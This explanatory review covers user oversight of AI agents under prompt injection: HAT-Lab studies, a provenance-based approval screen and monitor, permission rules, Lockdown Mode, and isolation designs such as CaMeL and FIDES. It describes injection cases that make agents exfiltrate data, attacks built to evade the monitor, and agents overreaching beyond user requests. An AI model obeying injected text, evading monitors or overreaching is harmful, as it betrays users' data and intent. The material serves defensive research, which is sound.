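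The two results are compatible. HAT-Lab's researchers suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge what the agent produced but don't question how it produced it. A good programmer can find a silent bug in the code. But in one of HAT-Lab's coding tasks, the agent recommended a malicious package because someone had planted a false guide in its knowledge base, and the code around such a recommendation can be flawless.

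Skill also doesn't guarantee that people look for security problems. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional developers doing security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure program either way. The researchers had told the developers that security would be assessed, but only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot.

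In both agent studies, people's confidence did not indicate whether they would notice a problem. Before HAT-Lab's tasks began, 75.3% of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, and the more confident ones noticed about as many attacks as the less confident ones (8.04% and 8.89%). Dissanayake and colleagues found that in 79% of the cases where people missed a silent bug, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. The developers who told Salerno and colleagues that they fully understood their agents may have been no better at noticing problems than these participants.

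### Warnings that raised trust

Some people who missed the attacks trusted AI more at the end of the experiment than at the start. This increase was often larger among people who had seen the constant reminder or the interrupting alert. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

That reaction is understandable, because a product that warns its users seems better looked after, just as a building with smoke alarms seems safer than one without. The mistake is to assume the warning has dealt with the danger. In HAT-Lab, the alert was the only protection, and it did nothing unless the participant checked.

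Pleasantness ratings showed a similar pattern. With the interrupting alert, people who missed the attacks rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, and people who noticed one rated it 3.96. The researchers conclude that users welcome some friction, but the people the alert failed to help liked it more. A company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could end up keeping the less effective ones.

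### From noticing to mental models

HAT-Lab's researchers conclude that people failed to notice a misled agent because of flawed mental models, not carelessness. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, because it measured whether people noticed something odd but didn't ask what they thought the agent could read, remember or pass on.

Someone could know that a tool's description can distort a price and still miss the extra $10 because they were busy planning a trip. One participant who didn't notice any alerts explained, "I was more focused on solving problems." Someone who believed that the agent's tools were completely separate could still spot "Universität" in a letter. The three beliefs are a sensible way to sort attacks, but the researchers didn't derive them from what participants reported.

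The researchers also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Their evidence is the medical task, in which a tampered questionnaire made a patient look severely depressed. Participants rated this attack the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the published example of the participants' survey asks for a severity rating only after revealing that the agent's output had been manipulated, and a rating given then can't show what people knew while they were working.

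It is also unclear which people are better at noticing attacks. Those who noticed one had started out with less trust in AI (p = 0.021 in the paper's text, 0.007 in its table), but another analysis in the paper found no relation between initial trust and noticing. Finding the agent's output inconsistent with expectations appeared to be the strongest predictor, but that is nearly the same as noticing a problem. Bad experiences with AI are the most convincing candidate, since people who had had them, or weren't sure, noticed 9.52% of attacks, compared with 5.04% for the rest.

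### Practising on simulated attacks

If bad experiences make people more alert, it might help to let them practise safely with agents under attack. HAT-Lab's researchers propose "security flight simulators" for this and offer their own platform as a prototype. Over 90% of participants who saw the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future.

The minority who succeeded stated this intention minutes after the event, and nobody tested them again. Dissanayake and colleagues did look at what people do next, over a much shorter period. People caught a silent bug in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a single trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but the alertness seems to wear off quickly.

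Employers have tried the same idea on a large scale with simulated phishing, in which they send staff fake scam emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this training didn't make them more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible.

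Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomized trial with over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1–2% of people fell for some emails and 30% fell for others. An employer that sent emails that were easier to spot later in the year could believe its training had worked, so the trial needed a group that got no training. HAT-Lab had no such group for its claim about caution.

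Part of the problem was that many people skipped the training, with over half of the sessions lasting less than 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues point out that these people may already have been more careful. HAT-Lab is interactive and holds people's attention for 40 minutes, so it might do better than a web page that staff close at once.

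Practice can also make people more likely to click on fake emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university. They estimate that clicking on a fake email and seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that nothing bad happened the first time. Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

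Training people to notice a misled agent would be harder than training them to spot a phishing email. People can see the email they have to judge, but an agent's user may never see the web page or tool description that misled the agent.

### Whose job it is

HAT-Lab's researchers argue that no technical defence is fully reliable, so the user often ends up as the last line of defence and should be prepared for it. They don't want users to be a substitute for technical defences.

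Others think it is wrong to ask people to watch for attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that people often have to click on unfamiliar links to do their work and that "being able to spot a phish is not their job". The attacker also needs only one person to fall for it. Schneier on Security's *Why Take9 Won’t Improve Cybersecurity* criticizes a campaign that told people to pause for nine seconds before clicking, on the grounds that nobody could do that all day and that such advice shifts blame away from the real causes of insecurity. Willison similarly complained that the main defence against prompt injection in ChatGPT's Atlas browser seemed to be expecting the user to carefully watch everything the agent did.

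The HAT-Lab results favour the second view. Even with well-timed alerts, people missed three-quarters of the attacks, in short tasks with few distractions. Companies should not rely on users' vigilance alone to protect a customer's mailbox from a stranger's web page.

Users who notice something can still help others by reporting it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the National Cyber Security Centre thinks training people to spot suspicious links is worthwhile, partly for this reason. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable amount of work. If the same attack reaches 50 people's agents and each person independently has an 8.6% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 99%. If each person's chance is instead 2.7%, the share who could identify the attack, the figure is about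 75%. Real figures would be lower, because some attacks leave nothing to see and many people who notice something odd won't report it. Reports also come too late to help people who have already lost data.

When HAT-Lab's participants were offered a list of protections, 61.1% chose real-time warnings and 55.8% chose periodic reminders. Only 31.7% chose isolating permissions and data between applications, although isolation could have kept information about the heart surgery out of the flight booking without relying on anyone to notice it.

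## Approval screens that show where data came from

HAT-Lab's alerts often sent people back to the agent's output when the evidence was elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that puts the relevant evidence next to the decision. They published their tests of it in November 2026.

### An invoice file with a forbidden history

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The task goes wrong like this:

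1. The agent reads a vendor's note, which contains planted instructions.
2. Following the note, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

An ordinary approval prompt shows only the last step, which looks harmless because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an unremarkable name. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file and remember the original restriction.

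Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted action completes a workflow the user has forbidden. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

### How the ledger records ancestry

A recorder outside the model logs every tool call the agent makes, with its arguments and effects, and never relies on the agent's account of what it did. The system uses this log to build a graph of which files and other data the agent derived from others, where it copied them, and who gained access to them. Like Li and colleagues' ConLeash, the system follows data from one file to the next.

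Suppose the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′. If L(z) is the recorded ancestry of z, the rule is

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs, even those that contributed nothing to its contents. This can make the file appear to contain information from sensitive sources when it doesn't, but it prevents the system from omitting a sensitive source from the file's history.

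Knowing where a file's data came from isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a file of totals comes from the raw rows just as a copy does. The system also has to check how the agent made the file and whether the user allowed that kind of processing. In this case, the agent may add up the rows but not copy them.

Before an important action, a monitor works out the action's combined effect and reaches one of three verdicts:

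- **Unknown:** the record of what led to the action is incomplete.
- **Violation:** the record is complete, and the effect breaks the user's policy.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete, and the effect doesn't break the policy.

The separate "unknown" verdict matters because some tools may not report everything they read or change. Without it, the monitor would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or wrongdoing.

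The approval screen quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement directly above the buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and the user can open the recorded events that support it. The screen doesn't display the verdict, so the user still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

### What 80 reviewers approved

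Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
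| Prompt with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the ordinary prompt and the full log, then by another 8.3 points with the ledger.

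Comparing the ledger with the log tests the ledger's design, because both contain exactly the same facts. The ordinary prompt leaves out most of those facts, so any screen that supplied them might have done better than the prompt. After the researchers adjusted for task type, workflow length and other differences, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger's layout probably helps, but the study is also compatible with no effect.

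People did decide about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and they answered slightly more questions about the requests correctly (81.7% against 76.7%, though this difference could also be chance). But using the ledger took twice as long as using an ordinary prompt and was much more demanding. People approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the ledger, compared with 105 with the log and 110 with the ordinary prompt. Hossain and colleagues say they can't rule out a meaningful loss of legitimate approvals.

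These drawbacks would matter more in everyday use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the study. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the ordinary prompt with the ledger would then stop about three more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours on approvals. That could be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but not for every file an agent opens. People might also become less attentive when nearly every request is harmless.

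The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, which is where people most need help. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with each screen, though thirty decisions are too few to be sure there is no difference. The researchers think a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest showing the chain step by step.

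### Testing the monitor without people

The study assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a real product, the monitor would have to work them out, and a violation it missed would not appear on the user's screen, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately.

The monitor detected 107 (89.2%) of the 120 cases where an agent was about to break the user's policy, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. It raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases.

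Removing parts of the monitor made it miss more of the 80 cumulative violations. It found 48 without the links between files, 16 without its memory of earlier steps, and 30 when it couldn't compare an action with the user's restriction. Without that comparison, it also raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking each action against what the user asked for.

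The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They used two agents based on small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B:

| Agent's model | Unsafe actions carried out in 120 malicious runs | Harmless tasks completed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no blocking | 52 | 104 |
| Llama, with blocking | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen, no blocking | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen, with blocking | 7 | 106 |

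The monitor's results look better than the human reviewers', but the tests were too different to compare directly. The monitor also had favourable conditions. When the researchers hid part of the record, it found only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Agents completed just 76.7% of harmless tasks because the monitor also blocked "unknown" cases. Attacks designed to get around the monitor reduced its detections to 60 of 80, and these attacks couldn't adapt further to its decisions.

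Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor handle clear cases and asking people about the unknown ones, while showing them what evidence is missing. People would get fewer prompts and could save their attention for decisions that need judgment. This would work less well with tools that leave many gaps in the record, because people would get many prompts with little evidence to go on.

### Faster checking and false confidence

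A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people found the agent's log long and repetitive and missed small but important errors. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a pizza order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. An agent's log of its own actions can contain errors that a separate recorder would avoid.

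The second study compared several summaries. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach seemed reasonable. They did worst with a flowchart of that approach, rejecting 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% when the summary listed the task's requirements. The tasks weren't evenly divided between the summaries, so part of that gap may come from some tasks being harder.

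For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement. Participants used this display for some tasks and the ordinary log for others.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
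| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy came from two correct results that people wrongly rejected when using the ordinary log. People judged 24 wrong results with each display, and the published averages imply that they missed the same number, 11, with both.

With so few participants, the time saving could be chance, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes no effect. But a plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a tick even when that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met.

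The ledger avoids this problem by using its own recorder and describing an action's effect without approving it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. However, all the ledger's statements were correct, and the researchers say the next step is to show people wrong or incomplete statements and see whether they notice.

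In their study of coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people ran tests and inspected output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent bug. They concluded that people need help recognizing when their evidence can't support their conclusion. Marking the gaps in an agent's record could help people recognize this, while a row of green ticks might make it harder.

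*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a workspace that links a research agent's results to the decisions behind them. The 14 participants reported understanding the agent's decisions better, and with less effort, than when they used an ordinary chat and file view. These reports are encouraging, but they don't show whether participants caught more errors, and people using Magentic-UI's new display also felt more confident when they were wrong.

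### Why users' own rules blocked less

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software.

Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user requested. For example, the agent tried to buy travel insurance, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

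One group of participants approved or refused each action individually. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and passed the rest to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time, including setup |
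|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Users' own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

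The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision between "allow" and "never". This was clearest for private information, which the agent never needed for its tasks. A "never" rule would have stopped the agent from overreaching without hindering those tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, because they had to set the rule without knowing what the agent would do.

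This doesn't explain why people with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action. Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it. But even counting the actions their rules blocked automatically, 60.4% of overreach went ahead in the rules group. People who had written rules may have felt they had already taken precautions, much as HAT-Lab's alerts made some people feel safer. Yan didn't test this, and the study can't identify the cause.

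In the "automated review" group, the reviewer allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other 10, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Participants therefore did all the blocking, and a reviewer that missed some overreach would have produced worse results.

Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake, because someone might welcome travel insurance they hadn't asked for. Yan checked this by asking people about their preferences before the simulated day. Writing rules didn't bring the results closer to those preferences than automated review did.

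Nobody had real money or messages at stake. Yan also recruited some participants later, only for the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. The results were similar when Yan excluded them, although that left only 16 people with rules. The study is good evidence against assuming that rules are safer because users wrote them, but weaker evidence against narrower rules. Yan suggests, for example, allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

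### How these designs compare with products in use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products and 59 research papers as of April 2026. It sorts the ways of keeping an agent within its user's wishes into five groups.

| Method | Products using it, out of 21 | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, services or networks | 16 | 4 |
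| Approval while the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Rules set by the user | 14 | 13 |
| Labels for how far to trust data | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks against the user's original request | 0 | 5 |

The ledger adds a record of data's origins to an approval prompt. Most of these products had approval prompts, but none offered users a record of origins. The survey attributes the lack of trust labels mainly to the fact that most users don't picture their data as having sources and levels of trust. Labelling it would also be a lot of work. The ledger avoids some of these problems because the recorder tracks the sources and the user only reads the result. By contrast, the research proposals with security labels that Michael and Roesner reviewed often let people label their own request, but not outside data or tools.

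The survey relied on public documents, so it could have missed safeguards they don't describe. Its counts of zero are also less clear-cut now, because Claude Code's auto mode compares an agent's actions with the user's messages, and OpenClaw labels the origin of its memories, although users don't assign those labels themselves.

Wang and colleagues argue that many companies have chosen approval, rules and limits because human participation is more reliable than automated checks alone. But companies may also choose these methods because they are familiar and easy to build. Yan's participants approved most of the overreach they saw under their own rules, so a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

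### Risk labels and Lockdown Mode

Some suppliers now label risky connections. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent, Codex. For example, the settings screen where developers can give Codex internet access shows the label with an explanation of the risks and of when such access is appropriate (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT's developer mode has the same label (*ChatGPT Developer mode*).

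According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the most common risk behind the label is prompt injection. OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover labelled features, so people who turn them on give up some contractual protection. The company plans to remove a label once it considers the risk sufficiently reduced.

According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, business customers who connect their own MCP servers to ChatGPT see a risk warning for each server and have to tick a box to continue. They can then use several servers in one conversation, but approving each one separately doesn't address how one server can affect another. Users also can't tell from a label on a feature or server that a particular file came from raw invoice rows.

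OpenAI's announcement and help pages give no figures on whether the labels change what people do. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appeared while people used AI. Participants said they checked important or doubtful claims more often, but in most logged interactions they continued without explicitly responding to the warning, and direct scrutiny didn't increase significantly. They rated 80% of the warnings about relying on health or legal advice as helpful, but only 8 of 18 warnings about private information. Those warnings responded to the conversation. A fixed label on a settings screen may have even less effect, since most people overlooked HAT-Lab's one-time notice.

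Lockdown Mode goes further by turning features off. OpenAI first offered it to organizations, then began extending it to personal accounts in June. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables features including agent mode and deep research. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, the method EchoLeak used to send data out of Copilot. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through connected apps, when these conflict with its protections.

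OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a mode meant to stop data from leaving, which is the last stage of an attack. It says that injected instructions can still enter the context through a stored page or an uploaded file and lead to a wrong answer, and that the mode can't guarantee that no data will leave. The mode doesn't affect Codex's internet access, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

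This protects users more dependably than a label because they don't have to notice an attack, but it also removes much of what makes an agent useful. The lunch agent would have to rely on stored restaurant pages and probably couldn't send Priya the invitation.

In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them to allow changes through trusted apps only when they are confident that a malicious person won't see the result. On that basis, an administrator could reasonably allow an agent to send files to the company's auditor. Lockdown Mode wouldn't stop the agent from sending report.csv, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the problem is in the file's history.

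## Agents built to enforce the separation users expect

Lockdown Mode makes an agent safer by cutting its connections. Some researchers have instead tried to keep the connections and build barriers inside the agent, so that picturing it as separate compartments would be more accurate. Three designs put the barrier in different places.

| Design | What it separates |
|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | One app from another |
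| CaMeL | The model that plans from the model that reads outside text |
| FIDES | Data with different origins and permitted readers |

### A separate model for each app

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, describe a system that runs each app in its own compartment, with its own model and memory. A central program called the hub receives the user's request, decides which apps it needs and gives each one only the data it requires. If the email app needs a file from the user's cloud drive, the exchange goes like this:

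1. The email app's compartment tells the hub what kind of help it needs, without knowing which other apps the user has.
2. The hub chooses the drive app and sends back a fixed format for the request and the reply.
3. The email app's compartment fills in the request. The hub asks the user for permission, then passes it on.
4. The drive app's compartment finds the file, and the hub asks the user again before returning it.

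Ordinary code carries these messages, so a persuasive email can't make the hub skip a step. The hub also makes its own plan before any app runs. If an app requests something outside that plan, the permission prompt includes a warning.

The tests of IsolateGPT included two scenarios that HAT-Lab also used. In the first, QuickRide's trick of inflating MetroHail's fare worked on an ordinary agent built for comparison. It failed on IsolateGPT because QuickRide's instructions reached only QuickRide's own model. In the heart surgery scenario, IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing personal data with the travel app, and a user who refused had to type in the details the booking needed.

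The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. 20.2% succeeded on the ordinary agent, while 7.6% reached a permission prompt on IsolateGPT, always with a warning. Whether those attacks succeed would depend on what the user clicks, which the researchers didn't test. A warning that appears only for unexpected requests may work better than a routine prompt, but people approve many requests they should refuse.

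IsolateGPT did as well as the ordinary agent on tasks that needed apps. It was slower, taking 49 seconds on average instead of 25 when several apps had to work together, and it cost 1.85 times as much to run. The timings don't include time for a person to read the prompts, because the researchers approved them automatically.

IsolateGPT doesn't try to stop an attack that stays inside one app. In the Pacman attack on GitHub, the agent reached the stranger's issue and the private repositories through the same server, so IsolateGPT would have put them in the same compartment. The main obstacle would have been a permission prompt before the agent posted the pull request.

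### A planner that never reads the messages

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a two-model arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

The first model sees the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him "Meeting at 3pm". Ordinary code runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the messages and returns an address. A message telling the agent to forward the whole channel to a stranger would have no effect, because the first model wrote the program without seeing it and the model that reads it can't send anything.

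But a message could still give a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks these records and allows or blocks the call. A suitable policy would block sending a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

This security makes the agent less flexible. The program can include choices and loops, but the planning model can't read a surprising result and think of a new approach. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with defences of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a test in which turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the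 share of banking tasks it completed.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which works step by step like an ordinary agent. It controls information flow by labeling data, as TaintDroid did on phones, and blocking actions that the labels don't permit. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

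When the agent combines data with trust levels t₁ and t₂ and permitted readers R₁ and R₂, the result gets the label

(the lower of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

In an ordinary agent loop, one untrusted web page makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the page in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model with no tools answer a question about the page. It can also open the variable and read the page, but the context then becomes untrusted for the rest of the task.

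### The lunch invitation with labels

Suppose the lunch agent works this way. It labels the user's request as trusted and public. The notes and the meetings the user has accepted are trusted, but only the user may read them. Web pages are untrusted and public. Kolluri and colleagues describe a rule for tools that send data out, which allows a call if it passes at least one of two tests:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make the call or its important details, such as the recipient.
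- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

The agent reads the calendar and the notes, then searches for a gluten-free lunch near Mill Lane. The search fails the second test because the search company isn't permitted to read the notes. It passes the first test because the agent hasn't read anything untrusted yet, and that is enough for it to go ahead.

The search results go into a variable. The separate model copies the name "Copper Pot" into another variable and tells the planner whether the restaurant is open on Tuesday, Thursday or neither. The planner then invites Priya for Thursday, with the variable as the location. What happens next depends on whether the planner has opened the restaurant's page:

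| Proposed action | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite Priya, with the page still hidden | Pass | Fail | Allowed |
| Send the notes to the restaurant, after opening the page | Fail | Fail | Blocked |
| Invite Priya, after opening the page | Fail | Fail | Blocked |

The second row shows the request that the hidden white text on the restaurant's page would have contained. The third shows the harmless invitation the user wanted, which was blocked because the planner had read one more page than it should have.

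The answer about the day comes from an untrusted page, so the policy has to make an exception for it. The exception is allowed because a choice from a short list can't carry an instruction. *L3M* (2026), which describes a similar reader for bug reports, calculates that a choice between three fixed answers gives a page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent. The page can still give a false answer about which day the restaurant is open.

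These labels do more to protect the user from strangers than to stop the agent from disclosing Priya's information. The search company still learned about her diet and her street. The planner's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, so a search that mentioned her plan to leave her job would have had the same label and gone ahead too. Requiring both tests would have stopped that search, but it would also have blocked the search for lunch, and it would have blocked the invitation unless the user had first listed Priya as a permitted reader.

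### Non-interference

The strongest guarantee in this field is called non-interference. It means that changing a secret or untrusted input can't change what a protected output shows. For secrets, let p be the public input, let s and s′ be any two possible secrets, and let V be everything an outsider can see. Then

V(p, s) = V(p, s′)

For trust, s and s′ are two versions of an untrusted web page, and V is the set of actions that the page must not affect. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the outputs.

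The lunch agent doesn't meet this standard, because a different restaurant page could have changed the day of the invitation. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive for agents. Applied to secrets, it would essentially bar an agent that had read something private from using any tool with publicly visible effects. FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from travelling directly to the wrong place but doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from the agent's actions. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when the user's bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance without mentioning it.

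Garby and colleagues found leaks of this kind in CaMeL. Suppose a program labels a customer "rich", changes the label to "not rich" if the balance is low, and then emails an attacker if the label is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the middle step, so CaMeL never records that the label depends on the balance, and the email goes out. They also found that whether CaMeL blocked a program could reveal one bit of a secret, and that repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts the user's initial request. If the user pasted a hostile email into the request, its instructions would presumably count as the user's own.

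Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies a form of non-interference. The guarantee still allows a program to reveal something by failing to finish, and developers can make explicit exceptions. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

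### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successes.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
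| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros are less surprising given how the test was set up. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the policies already marked every field where an attack would appear. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as an email that made it write a misleading summary.

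Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the policy checks, except in travel. There, the policies already allowed most of the tools, and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

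### Asking less and recovering more

Kolluri and colleagues argue that figures like these make secure agents look worse than they are. Secure agents had to work without any human help, while the ordinary agents they were compared with acted as if a user had approved everything. Real products often ask for approval before important actions. The researchers therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

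| Agent | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA is an improved version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

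The researchers assumed that users would always approve legitimate actions and stop attacks. The studies of approval prompts suggest that users won't always do so, and a mistake is more serious when a user vouches for an email, because the agent can then follow every instruction in it.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read untrusted material in a disposable branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its labels. For example, the branch reads a public bug report and returns only a ticket number and a severity from a fixed list. The system then discards the branch's conversation, so the main agent never reads the report and can still update internal records. When a policy blocks an action, the system also suggests permitted ways to proceed, such as getting a manager's approval for that one action.

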